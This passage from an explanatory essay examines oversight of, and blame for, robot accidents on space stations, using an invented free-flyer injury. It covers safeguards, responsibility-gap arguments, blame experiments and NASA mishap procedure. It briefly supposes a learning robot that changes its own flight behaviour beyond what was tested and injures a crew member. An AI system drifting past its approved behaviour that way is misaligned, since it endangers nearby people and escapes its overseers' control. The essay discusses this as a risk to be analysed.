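The survey has serious limits. About 63% of the respondents were analog astronauts, and only about 30% had flown in space. They also chose to take part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Anderson gives a margin of error of ±17.6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. Even in a random sample, finding that none of 25 people favoured full autonomy would be compatible with roughly one person in ten favouring it. The responses are also opinions about AI on long missions in general, so they can't show whether an override would work.

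One respondent asked whether an AI system could injure someone faster than a human could reasonably prevent it. This respondent was willing to accept a higher risk of failure if a person could step in quickly enough. Another would accept a system that outperformed humans even if it couldn't explain every decision.

Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson heard similar demands when they interviewed three astronauts and 12 spaceflight experts for *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*. One engineer wanted equipment to work "ten times out of ten", and an astronaut wanted control over it without having to ask the ground. The interviews were about voice assistants, but local control matters even more for a robot that can hit people.

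### What would work better

If people can't be relied on to react in time, designers can give them more time, make a collision less harmful or stop the robot from getting close. The crew-time figures below are estimates based on how each remedy works, not measurements.

| Remedy | Cost in crew time | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Seconds per action | The approver has the same wrong map, or the scene changes afterwards |
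| Keep-out zones | Minutes whenever someone moves equipment | Nobody updates the zones, or the module is too narrow |
| Dedicated watcher | The whole length of the task | The watcher's attention drifts, or five seconds is too short |
| Force and speed limits | Almost none | A slow robot can still trap a hand, and heavy loads carry more energy |

Approving a robot's actions in advance can take less time than steering it by hand. In the moon-rock experiment by He and colleagues, the average time per rock fell from 47.65 to 18.43 seconds, although people placed the rocks more precisely with the joystick. Requiring approval is still slower than letting the robot act without it. Approval would not have prevented the invented accident, because ground control had in effect approved the trip by ordering it, and the case wasn't on the map.

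Keep-out zones, which the software forbids the robot to enter, depend on the same map. A zone that follows each person would be better, but it needs sensors that can reliably find people, and it takes up scarce space. The working area in Kibo was 1.5 metres wide, so a zone reaching 1.5 metres from a person's body would block the whole module. The robot would have to wait for the person to finish, or the person would have to stop work and move.

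A dedicated watcher uses up much of the crew time the robot is meant to save, and adding a second may not make the trip much safer. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Participants who had been warned about the bias and urged to verify the system did better. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success with similar training and prompts, so telling a watcher to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

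A hold-to-run control, which the overseer must keep holding for the robot to move, is an inexpensive addition. In the invented accident, it would have stopped the robot when the overseer let go and left. Trains have a related device, the dead man's handle. The train-driver study found that people in the simulator almost never missed the response it requires, and concluded that misses become an insensitive measure of attention once the response is automatic. So a hold-to-run control can detect that the overseer has left, but not that she is daydreaming.

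Speed limits improve safety the most for the least crew time. At 0.1 metres per second instead of 0.3, the robot takes 15 seconds to cover the 1.5 metres, which leaves the attentive overseer 10 seconds to spare. The impact energy falls to a ninth, from 4.5 joules to 0.5 for the assumed 100 kilograms. If the hand and bag bring the robot to rest within a centimetre, the average force drops from 450 newtons to 50. The trip along Kibo takes about a minute instead of 20 seconds, but the delay hardly matters unless somebody has to watch the robot.

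The robot's force still needs a limit, because even a slow robot can pin a hand against a wall if its thrusters keep pushing. The robot needs to detect the contact and back away on its own. These limits would work even if nobody was watching and a case was missing from the robot's map.

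## Who deserves blame when a person and a machine both fail?

Several people usually deserve some of the blame, and the person nearest the machine may get more than she deserves. How much each person deserves depends on what they could control and what they knew. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns, nobody may have had enough control over it to deserve blame.

### Control and knowledge

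An astronaut who knocks a switch while unconscious normally doesn't deserve blame, because she has no control over what follows. The same is true of an astronaut who presses the wrong switch because somebody else mislabelled it, since she has control but lacks knowledge. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, sets strict conditions for responsibility: the person must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely and have suitable alternatives to choose from. Most people would add that she can deserve blame for what she should have known, and much of the dispute about learning machines is about this addition.

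An excuse also fails if the overseer brought it on herself. If she puts on headphones, she can't plead that she didn't hear the alarm. In the invented accident, an unwatched free-flyer crushes a man's hand against an equipment case missing from its map. The overseer was elsewhere and had no control at the moment of the injury, but she did have some when she left. An investigator should therefore ask whether, when she left, she knew the robot was moving and could have told ground control to stop it.

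According to Matthias, the operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. An operator who burns down her house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Some accidents are nobody's fault even under this rule. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. A sandstorm blocks the view and the vehicle falls into a hole. He wouldn't hold the technician responsible, or anyone else, and society would bear the cost. (One could still ask who decided to drive in a sandstorm.)

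### The responsibility gap

Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns. It stores images of the ground it has covered, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, but this time the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle's choice depended on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

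His general argument combines the control condition with five claims:

1. As programming moves from written instructions to trained neural networks and programs that evolve, programmers lose the ability to check a machine's behaviour line by line and correct it.
2. The environment in which a machine works increasingly shapes its behaviour, and the programmer can't predict that environment.
3. A machine that has to adapt must keep learning on the job by trial and error, so some of its errors are unavoidable and are not defects.
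4. Human supervision is often impossible because the machine has better information or works too fast, or because a supervisor would cost too much.
5. People can't give up such machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work.

If the first four claims are true, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over a particular error to deserve blame for it. That is enough to show that a gap exists. The fifth claim rules out the obvious way to avoid the gap, which is to do without the machine.

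The argument fits today's station robots rather loosely. The neural network in the Astrobee planning test finished learning beforehand, and a conventional solver produced the final path. The space lawyers Martin and Freeland raise a similar worry about CIMON, a talking robot that helps astronauts on the ISS, although the initial version couldn't teach itself and needed active human instruction. They warn of an "accountability gap" because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They say the programmer will remain responsible in most circumstances, provided that person can be identified.

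Matthias's claim about supervision fits a station best, since distances are short and crew time is scarce. But supervision that is "too expensive" is still possible. If a station operator leaves a robot unwatched to save an astronaut's time, somebody made that decision and could have decided otherwise.

The invented accident doesn't depend on learning at all, so it needs a variant to test the argument properly. Suppose the free-flyer adjusts its own flying in orbit to save thruster effort, and over several weeks it learns to swing a loaded bag wide around corners. This time the case is on the map and the overseer is watching, but the bag hits the man's hand before she can react. Nobody chose the wide turn, and it wasn't in the software that the supplier tested. (Matthias has a similar example, in which an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and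 then runs into a child.)

### Is there really a gap?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies by whether philosophers doubt that such gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them and worry. The doubters often point out that a machine has many people behind it. Instead of looking for one person who controlled the robot at the moment of impact, they trace the harm back to everyone whose earlier choices led to it. In the original invented accident, there are plenty of candidates:

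| Person | What they could have done | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Asked the ground to stop the robot before she left | That the trip was under way |
| Ground operator | Held the robot until the overseer returned | That she had left |
| Whoever called her away | Asked somebody else, or waited | That she was overseeing a robot |
| Whoever moved the case | Reported its new position | That the robot relied on a stored map |
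| Supplier's designers | Limited the robot's speed and force | That maps go out of date |

Each of them may deserve some blame if they had, or should have had, the knowledge in the last column. Each may also have a decent excuse. The person who moved the case had never heard of the map, the designers assumed that crews would report such changes, and the ground operator thought the overseer was still there. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that it becomes hard to find anyone who deserves blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that finding who deserves blame gets harder as systems become more complex.

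Better records would solve the part of this problem that comes from missing evidence. The rest is harder, because five small oversights can produce a serious injury even if none of the five people did anything seriously wrong. Giving each person a numerical share wouldn't help, since it would measure how much the outcome depended on them rather than how much they were at fault. But somebody should have made sure that an overseer couldn't leave without people on the ground finding out, and the obvious candidates are the people who run the station. Tracing responsibility therefore works well for the original accident.

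It also applies better to the learning robot than Matthias allows. Although nobody chose the wide turn, someone decided to let a heavy robot change how it flew while people worked beside it. That person couldn't have predicted this particular turn, which Matthias thinks matters a great deal. He argues that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible for one.

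His critics have a good answer in the ordinary idea of negligence. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract on how people assign blame, describes an argument by Köhler and colleagues that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Someone who drives too fast through a village doesn't know which child might run out, but deserves blame for the risk. The same holds for a robot. If we assume that it has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting somebody on each trip and makes 200 trips a year, the chance of at least one collision in a year is

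$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.18$$

A manager who knew these figures could foresee a collision, but not when, how or to whom it would happen. Whether accepting an 18% risk is negligent depends on how bad the injuries could be and how easily the manager could have reduced the risk. A lower speed limit takes up almost no crew time, so failing to set one would be hard to excuse.

Other critics hold that those who deploy a machine take on responsibility in advance. Matthias himself says that an operator who uses a machine according to its specification signals that she accepts responsibility for it. On this view, a station operator that knowingly switches on a robot that learns by trial and error accepts responsibility for its errors. The injured man can then ask the station operator for an explanation, and perhaps for money. But this doesn't establish that the station operator is to blame.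 Suppose it tested the robot thoroughly, limited its speed and force and kept its working area clear, and the robot still broke the man's finger. The station operator's managers would owe him an explanation, but they may have done nothing wrong.

Having people accept responsibility in advance can also be unfair to those in lower ranks. The overseer could sign a form that makes her responsible for the robot, but the signature wouldn't let her react any faster.

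In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, so he rejects both the pessimists who want to restrict autonomous machines and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several aspects, so people can still demand answers or changes even if they find nobody blameworthy. Matthias makes the gap look wider than it is by discussing moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of his paper. If we keep the two apart, the man hurt by the learning robot may have nobody to blame, but the station operator still has to explain the accident, and who pays still depends on a contract.

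Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option involves a serious moral loss. If a station machine had to seal a hatch during an air leak with someone still on the far side, it might spare a crew member from making that choice and living with it. The argument is reasonable for emergencies, but it doesn't extend to routine deliveries, because a robot that crushes someone's hand while carrying bags hasn't spared anyone a tragic choice.

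The critics' argument is more convincing for the robots that stations use now. Matthias shows that a person can lack control over a particular error without having been careless at the time, but that is also true of many accidents with ordinary machines. A learning robot leaves a gap in blame only if the people who chose to use it took reasonable care and it still did something that none of them had reason to expect. In that case, it may be right to conclude that nobody deserves blame.

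### Meaningful human control

If gaps open because people lack control, one remedy is to require a kind of control that keeps them closed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes "meaningful human control" as a concept for studying how much influence and awareness a person needs over an action. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known account in 2018. It has two conditions:

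- *Tracking.* The system responds reliably to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive in the circumstances.
- *Tracing.* At least one person connected with the system's design or use understands what it can do, where it fails and what its likely effects are, and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

"System" can include the people around a machine as well as the machine. A simple robot that wouldn't satisfy tracking alone may do so together with an alert overseer who can stop it in time.

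The invented accident can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking one. Suppose the ground operator knows the robot thoroughly, including that it will fly into anything missing from its map, and accepts that she'll have to answer for the trip. A man's hand in the robot's path is a decisive reason to stop. But nothing responds to that reason, because the robot can't detect the hand, the overseer has gone and the ground operator doesn't know about the case.

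A different invented robot, on a commercial station, reliably detects people, slows down and gives way to them. But the company that built it has closed, and the station's staff know only how to start it and give it a destination. None of them knows what conditions would make its sensors fail, so nobody understands the robot well enough to answer for it. If it later hurt someone, the managers would deserve blame for putting it to work without finding out its limits.

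Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop does not determine whether these conditions are met. A person who approves a trip from an outdated map is in the loop, but the tracking condition is not satisfied. A robot that backs away on contact can respond to a person's hand even when nobody is watching.

The account doesn't specify how reliable tracking has to be, and people on a station may disagree about which reasons are decisive. For example, a customer might want her samples in the freezer before they thaw, while the commander wants the module clear of moving robots. Most people would put the crew's safety first, but someone has to settle the many less dramatic conflicts before the robot flies.

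### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person can similarly protect a machine. People blame the nearest human for an accident over which she had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

Elish studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage. One was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but a control room light showed the command to close the valve, not its actual position. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Another was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. They stalled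 the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

In both cases, the people at the controls made serious mistakes after equipment misled them or left them to handle a crisis with little warning. Elish chose these accidents because they illustrate the pattern, so they can show that it occurs but not how often. The blame that the Mir crew received for the 1997 collision may be an example from orbit.

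One objection is that operators are sometimes plainly negligent. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Awad and Levine (2020) recount that neither the car nor its backup driver noticed her in time. The car's software identified the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but failed to brake, and the driver braked too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly and failing to supervise its drivers properly. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

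This case supports both Elish and her critics. The driver had a working brake and could have watched the road, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat. But she was doing a dull job in which people's attention predictably fades, for a company that had taken few precautions against this. Both were negligent, and blaming the driver doesn't make the company less to blame.

Investigators should therefore use the term "moral crumple zone" only at the end of an inquiry. It implies that people blamed someone more than she deserved, which nobody can know before finding out how much control she had. If the overseer in the invented accident left to look out of the window, she deserves a good deal of blame. If mission control called her away and assured her that the robot would wait, she deserves little or none, even though the procedure names her as the person in charge of stopping it.

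### Whom people blame in practice

Psychologists usually study blame by describing invented accidents to volunteers. Awad, Levine and six colleagues ran five such studies, in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and can intervene. Either driver can be a person or a machine. Participants rated the person and either the car or its manufacturer from 0 to 100.

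In some versions, the primary driver was driving safely until the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on whichever driver made the mistake. In the first study, a mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, and it made little difference whether that driver was a person or a machine.

In other versions, the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. This is the situation in the invented accident, with the robot as the primary driver and the overseer as the secondary one. Here the person got more blame than the machine:

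| Study | Participants | Materials | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Similar descriptions, compared with cars that have one driver | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same approach with a nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

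The difference runs in the same direction across the studies, but its size varies. In the largest and most representative study, participants rated the person only 2.6 points higher than the machine, which scored about 66. A gap that small is unlikely to decide whom the public blames after a real accident. The ratings in the first three studies also combine blame with causal responsibility, so they can't show whether participants thought the person had done something wrong or had merely contributed more.

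A more interesting result for stations is that participants blamed a machine less when its backup was a person. In the first study, they gave it 57 points of blame, compared with 68 when its backup was another machine, although the machine did exactly the same thing in both cases. Awad and Levine worry that juries may therefore be too lenient with manufacturers. A robot supplier could benefit in the same way by appointing an overseer, even one with no realistic chance of stopping the robot.

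In TU Delft's study of partly automated cars, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants likewise primarily blamed the driver, even though they recognised that she had become less able to avoid the crash. Explaining to the public that someone had lost control therefore won't necessarily stop people from blaming her.

Foresight may explain some of this. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people held occupants of driverless cars responsible because they expected the occupants to foresee the consequences of using the cars, not because they thought the occupants had more control. An astronaut who agrees to work with a robot might face similar expectations, though she probably has far less choice than someone who orders a driverless taxi.

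#### Does autonomy shift blame to the robot?

In an experiment from North Carolina State University, 164 people read about workplace failures by human-robot teams and divided the blame between the worker, the robot and the circumstances. According to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*, participants typically blamed the worker when the worker operated the robot, but blamed the robot when it worked alone and the worker only monitored it. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) describe the findings more cautiously in *Who is responsible?*, reporting that an autonomous robot got almost as much blame as the person, rather than most of it. In both accounts, the robot got a larger share of the blame when it was autonomous.

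People blame equipment more for an accident when it is called an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine". *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) used 24 accident descriptions that called the equipment one or the other and were otherwise identical. Each participant read eight. On a seven-point scale, the robot label raised blame by 0.29 points among 145 people and by 0.35 among another 143, a small but clear effect. In the first of these studies, participants also rated how much they blamed the manager in charge of safety, and the label made no difference to that rating.

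*In the loop, out of sync* tested how much different kinds of human control matter. In the first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They rated the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. Ratings of the human parties were very similar in the version where the nurse had to approve the AI's decision and the one where the nurse only watched and could intervene. Those ratings were markedly different in the version where no human was involved after deployment, especially for the nurse. The AI's rating stayed about the same in all three versions.

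A second experiment with 520 people varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. This affected ratings of the IT staff and the board but made no significant difference to ratings of the nurse or the AI. The effects explain only about 2% and 3% of the variance, which is fairly small by the usual standards, although the abstract calls them pronounced. Philosophers designed these conditions partly to determine when someone can fairly take responsibility, but participants judged the nurse much the same whether the system met them or not.

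Unlike some other experiments, the three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether a person or a machine. Blaming one party more led participants to blame the other less. That conflicts with Dawtry and Callan's finding about the manager, perhaps because their manager was a supervisor in the background rather than one of two parties acting together.

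Together, the experiments support the idea that mistakes matter most. They give weaker support to a general bias against humans, which shrank to almost nothing in the best sample and didn't appear in Meier and colleagues' work.

#### Social identity

Stedtler and Leventi examine whether social identity affects blame after a robot's error. Their paper is a philosophical argument and presents no experimental data of its own. They argue that people often confuse moral rules with social expectations, and that robots designed to resemble members of a particular group may reinforce this confusion. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Mahmood and Huang in which male participants preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices.

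They also suggest that when a robot fails, people may expect members of already disadvantaged groups to repair the damage and may blame them disproportionately if they don't. Robots in public places already rely on such help, for instance from workers who clear a path for delivery robots. On a station, the crew member who always frees a stuck robot could come to seem responsible for it, though nobody assigned her that job. The idea is plausible but still needs testing, preferably with crews of several nationalities and ranks.

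### From blame to evidence

These experiments measure whom people blame, which doesn't settle whom they should blame. The accidents in Dawtry and Callan's study differed only in one label, which can't change how much blame anyone deserves. The effect of a human backup on the machine's rating is harder to dismiss as an error, because adding a second person might change how responsibility is divided. Deciding whether it does requires an argument about control and knowledge.

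Most participants were also members of the public who read a few paragraphs and had nothing at stake. Witnesses on a station know each other, saw part of what happened and may fear for their next flight. *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, by Jia, Wu and Sundar, starts from research on self-serving bias, which suggests that people may credit a machine with more influence when a joint task goes badly. In the invented accident, the overseer could sincerely remember the robot as more independent than it was, while the engineer who designed it could sincerely remember that she had more time than she did.

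An investigator should ask witnesses what they saw, knew and could do before asking what they think went wrong. "Where were you when the robot entered the module?" is a better opening than "Why didn't you stop it?", which assumes that the witness could have. There is also no harm in calling the robot by its name until the logs show what it was doing by itself. Calling it "the autonomous robot" in every interview could bias each witness slightly in the same direction, and their agreement would then look like independent evidence.

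Stedtler and Leventi point out that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, which can lead them to blame victims. Once people know that the bag crushed the man's hand, the case on the wall looks like an obvious danger and he looks careless for working beside it. Investigators also know the outcome, but they can partly protect themselves from this bias by first writing down what each person could see at each moment, using only information available at the time.

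Investigators should be careful when they report design faults. In the hospital experiment, a system that failed the tracking and tracing conditions changed how participants judged the designers and the board, but participants did not blame the nurse any less. A report that lists the robot's faults and then adds that the overseer "failed to intervene" could leave readers blaming her just as much as if the robot had no faults. If she had no realistic chance to stop the robot, the report should say so in the same sentence.

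## What is an accident investigation allowed to decide?

A safety investigation can decide what happened, why it happened and what has to change, but normally not who deserves blame or who must pay. In the invented accident, the man whose hand the free-flyer crushed could read an excellent report and still not learn whether anyone had wronged him.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) calls these the factual, explanatory and practical questions. The factual question here is where the robot, the unmapped equipment case and each person were at every moment. The explanatory question is why the overseer had left and why the map was out of date, and what that reveals about how the station works. The practical question is how to prevent the next such injury, which will probably involve a different overseer and a different misplaced object.

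### Why investigators leave blame out

For decades, aviation's international rules, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, have made preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. Winfield and colleagues explain that the information investigators collect after a major air accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. However, the authorities can order disclosure if they decide that its benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

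The main benefit is that people speak more candidly. The overseer may be the only person who knows whether she realised the robot was moving when she left. If her answer could end her flying career, she has a strong reason to be vague, and the investigators may never learn that the schedule gave her two jobs at once.

NASA likewise says its investigations are meant to determine the cause and recommend how to prevent a recurrence. Its *Mishap, Incident, and Close Call Investigation* (2003), a now-inactive directive for the Goddard centre, excluded culpability and liability from investigations and barred managers from using the safety process to justify discipline.

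A drawback of the no-blame principle is that anyone who wants to settle blame has to start a second inquiry and interview the same witnesses again, when their memories are worse, and often nobody does. The crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 went badly wrong, and Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes a NASA worker who complained, 11 months later, that "there's been no accountability at all, from any organization". Managers have to be willing to take up that complaint separately, because a no-blame investigation can't answer it.

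Confidentiality is also weaker on a station than in an airline. In a crew of seven, everyone aboard will know who "a crew member" is. NASA has an anonymous reporting system in which an outside contractor removes identifying details, but it would have been awkward to use from orbit because the person reporting had to print a form and mail it to Maryland (French, 2021, *NASA Mishap Investigation Processes and Resources*).

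### NASA's mishap procedure

NASA's procedure dates from 1966, when a faulty thruster sent the Gemini VIII capsule tumbling with two astronauts aboard. The current version, NPR 8621.1D, was due to expire on 6 July 2025, but NASA still listed it among its directives at the end of May 2026. Its replacement, version E, was "nearing completion" in February 2025, according to NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025).

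The procedure sorts events by severity. Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024), a guide to the terms that different US agencies use, gives these thresholds:

| Class | Injury or illness | Direct cost of damage and mission failure |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | Death or permanent total disability | $2 million or more |
| Type B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $500,000 to under $2 million |
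| Type C | Days away from work, restricted duty or a job transfer, or one or two people in hospital | $50,000 to under $500,000 |
| Type D | A less serious injury that US workplace rules require employers to record | $20,000 to under $50,000 |
| Close call | First aid at most, but a mishap was possible | Under $20,000, but a mishap was possible |

Either column is enough to put an event in a class, and some aircraft losses also count as Type A.

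If the man's fingers heal after a few weeks of restricted duty, his injury is a Type C mishap. If he permanently loses the use of one, it is Type B. If the bag misses his hand by a centimetre, the event is a close call. The robot, the map and the absent overseer are the same in all three cases. The hospital admission criterion also makes little sense in orbit, where there is no hospital.

A mishap's class helps determine how thoroughly it is investigated. French says that NASA investigates every mishap but applies its full root cause analysis to Types A and B and to close calls with high visibility. Other investigators can choose to use it. An ordinary Type C hand injury could therefore get a much shorter inquiry, even though the injury might reveal just as much about the robot.

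An investigation begins only after someone declares a mishap. NASA did not declare one during the Starliner flight, which it has since classed as a Type A mishap. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the agency's safety advisory panel found this failure contradicted the intent of the procedure. The panel recommended that NASA require timely declarations.

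#### Securing evidence

On the ground, an interim response team takes over once the scene is safe. Its members photograph the scene, preserve evidence that won't last, collect written statements, lock away equipment and record who handles each item. They then give everything to the investigators.

On a station, the crew, including the people involved, would have to do most of this themselves. Treating the man's injury comes first, and somebody may have to move the robot and the bag to reach him. A few photographs taken before anyone tidies up would help a lot, because a case floating loose an hour later doesn't show how it had been strapped down. Meanwhile, controllers on the ground can save the commands and the video.

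#### Appointing the investigators

Under an older edition of NASA's procedure, the severity class also determines which official appoints the investigators and which officials must endorse their report. The investigation may be assigned to a single investigator, a team or a formal board. French says that the group includes a safety specialist and a human factors specialist, both federal employees. Another official, who has no vote, makes sure that the others follow the procedure. Outside experts can join only as nonvoting consultants.

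This gives the board some independence from the people who ran the robot, but not from NASA. NASA's *Reporting, Investigating, and Recordkeeping for Mishaps*, a flow chart for its Langley centre, has the investigators submit their report to the official who appointed them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate agency that doesn't run the airlines it investigates.

NASA hasn't always kept even this distance. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* (Wattles, 2026) reports that the agency first let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later called that decision "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". US law requires the president to appoint an independent commission after a disaster such as the loss of a crewed NASA spacecraft, but not after an injury such as a crushed hand.

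#### Witnesses and the report

The same older edition includes a statement that investigators must read to each witness before a formal interview. It tells witnesses that the purpose isn't to place blame and that NASA will keep their testimony confidential as far as the law allows. It also warns that a court could order the testimony released, so what an overseer tells investigators may not stay confidential.

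The report then sets out the facts, analysis, findings and recommendations, and can include a minority report if a member disagrees. NASA officials have to endorse the full report and authorise its release.

French ranks recommendations from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, keeping it away from people, reducing the harm, and warning people about a remaining risk. She says that if investigators merely recommend following an existing requirement, they haven't found all the causes. By that standard, a report that merely told overseers to stay with the robot, as the procedure already says, would have missed some of the causes.

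### Where to stop asking "why"

NASA uses several terms for causes, and they differ mainly in how far back the investigators have gone:

- A *proximate cause* is an event or condition that directly produced the harm. Without it, the harm wouldn't have occurred.
- An *intermediate cause* is a link between the proximate cause and whatever lies further back.
- A *root cause* is an underlying factor, usually organisational, that created the proximate cause. Removing it would also have prevented the harm, and an accident can have several.
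- A *contributing factor* may have helped to produce the harm, but removing it alone wouldn't have prevented it.

To check whether one thing caused another, French asks whether the suspected cause came before the effect or happened at the same time and place, whether it was necessary for the effect, and whether it was sufficient by itself. If it wasn't sufficient, investigators have to look for the missing causes.

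It is hard to show that the overseer's absence was necessary for the injury. Under the earlier time budget, an attentive overseer in the module would have had five seconds to respond and needed all five. If she would have been slightly too late anyway, her absence wasn't necessary for the injury, and "contributing factor" is the strongest term that fits. A half-second difference in her estimated reaction time could therefore determine whether the report lists her among the causes.

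How far back to go matters more. All four answers below can be true of the invented accident at once, but an investigation that stops at one of them directs attention to one party:

| Last question answered | Answer | Who has to change something |
|---|---|---|
| Why did nobody stop the robot? | The overseer had left. | The overseer |
| Why did the planner choose a path through the case? | It knew only the obstacles on its stored map. | The planner's supplier |
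| Why did the overseer leave during the trip? | The schedule gave her another task, and nobody had to tell the ground. | The station operator |
| Why did reviewers approve the robot? | They assumed that someone would always be watching. | The safety panel and the station operator |

*Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of NASA training slides, warns against stopping at the part or the person that failed. NASA also has rules for when to stop. According to French, investigators keep asking why until they reach:

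1. the root causes, including all the organisational factors that exert control over the system
2. a problem that neither NASA nor a NASA contractor can correct
3. an event or condition that isn't an anomaly
4. a point where they lack the data to continue.

The first rule is good, but any of the other three could end this investigation early. If the planner's supplier works for a private station owner and not for NASA, NASA may be unable to correct the planner's design. People strap equipment to walls every day, so the misplaced case might not count as an anomaly. And if the robot doesn't record which version of the map it used, there may be no data. Investigators may have to stop in each case, but the report should state which rule applied, or readers will assume that the last cause named was the deepest.

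### Two methods on the same accident

The layered-defences model, often called the Swiss cheese model, treats safety as a series of barriers, each with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Winfield and colleagues describe the model as one of the most widely used, and NASA based its own tool for analysing human error on it.

In the invented accident, every layer had a hole. The safety reviewers assumed someone would always be watching, the schedule double-booked the overseer, the map did not include the case, the overseer had left, and the robot's speed and force limits let it push hard enough to break fingers. This list is quick to draw up and makes it hard to blame only the overseer. But it presents the holes as separate faults that happened to line up.

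Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Her model is called STAMP, and investigators apply it to an accident using a method called CAST. They first state the rule that should have kept people safe, for example that no free-flyer moves near a person unless someone is ready to stop it. They then diagram who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each person or machine in the diagram, they ask what it did, what picture of the situation it acted on and why its action made sense given that picture. Finally, they look for weaknesses in the system as a whole, such as poor coordination between companies.

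On this analysis, the ground operator could have held the robot, but she thought the overseer was in the module and had not been told otherwise. The planner could have steered around the case, but its map had not been updated to show it. These are two unrelated holes in the layered model but the same fault in Leveson's, because in both cases someone changed the situation in the module and the change wasn't reported to whoever or whatever was controlling the robot. This suggests that keeping the robot still until the crew have confirmed both the overseer's presence and the contents of the module would be a better remedy than two separate reminders.

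CAST also works better for the learning robot discussed earlier, which taught itself to swing loads wide around corners. The overseer was watching, the map was right and no part had broken, so an investigator looking for failed barriers might find little. An investigator using CAST would ask who was supposed to limit how far the robot could change the way it flew, and how that person would have known about the change.

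However, CAST takes more work and requires information about how each organisation makes decisions, which a private supplier may not want to share. It also has no natural stopping point, since investigators can always add another manager to the diagram. The layered model is probably enough for a minor injury, but CAST is worth the extra effort for an accident in which several controllers each did something reasonable, though neither method measures blame.

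### When several organisations are involved

Under the ISS agreement, each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals aboard. If a NASA robot injured a European astronaut in the Japanese module, three partners would have a claim to investigate, and no general rule gives the lead to the robot's owner.

It is sensible to settle who will lead an investigation before launch. French says that NASA programmes must have contingency plans covering international agreements and which plan takes precedence. NASA also draws up short agreements, known as trifolds, that assign the investigation according to the phase of the mission and the severity of the event. The lead could be NASA, the commercial provider or a government agency such as the NTSB. Under an interim directive issued in 2024, NASA helps companies and partners, if they ask, after a death on the American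 side of the ISS, but lesser injuries get less attention.

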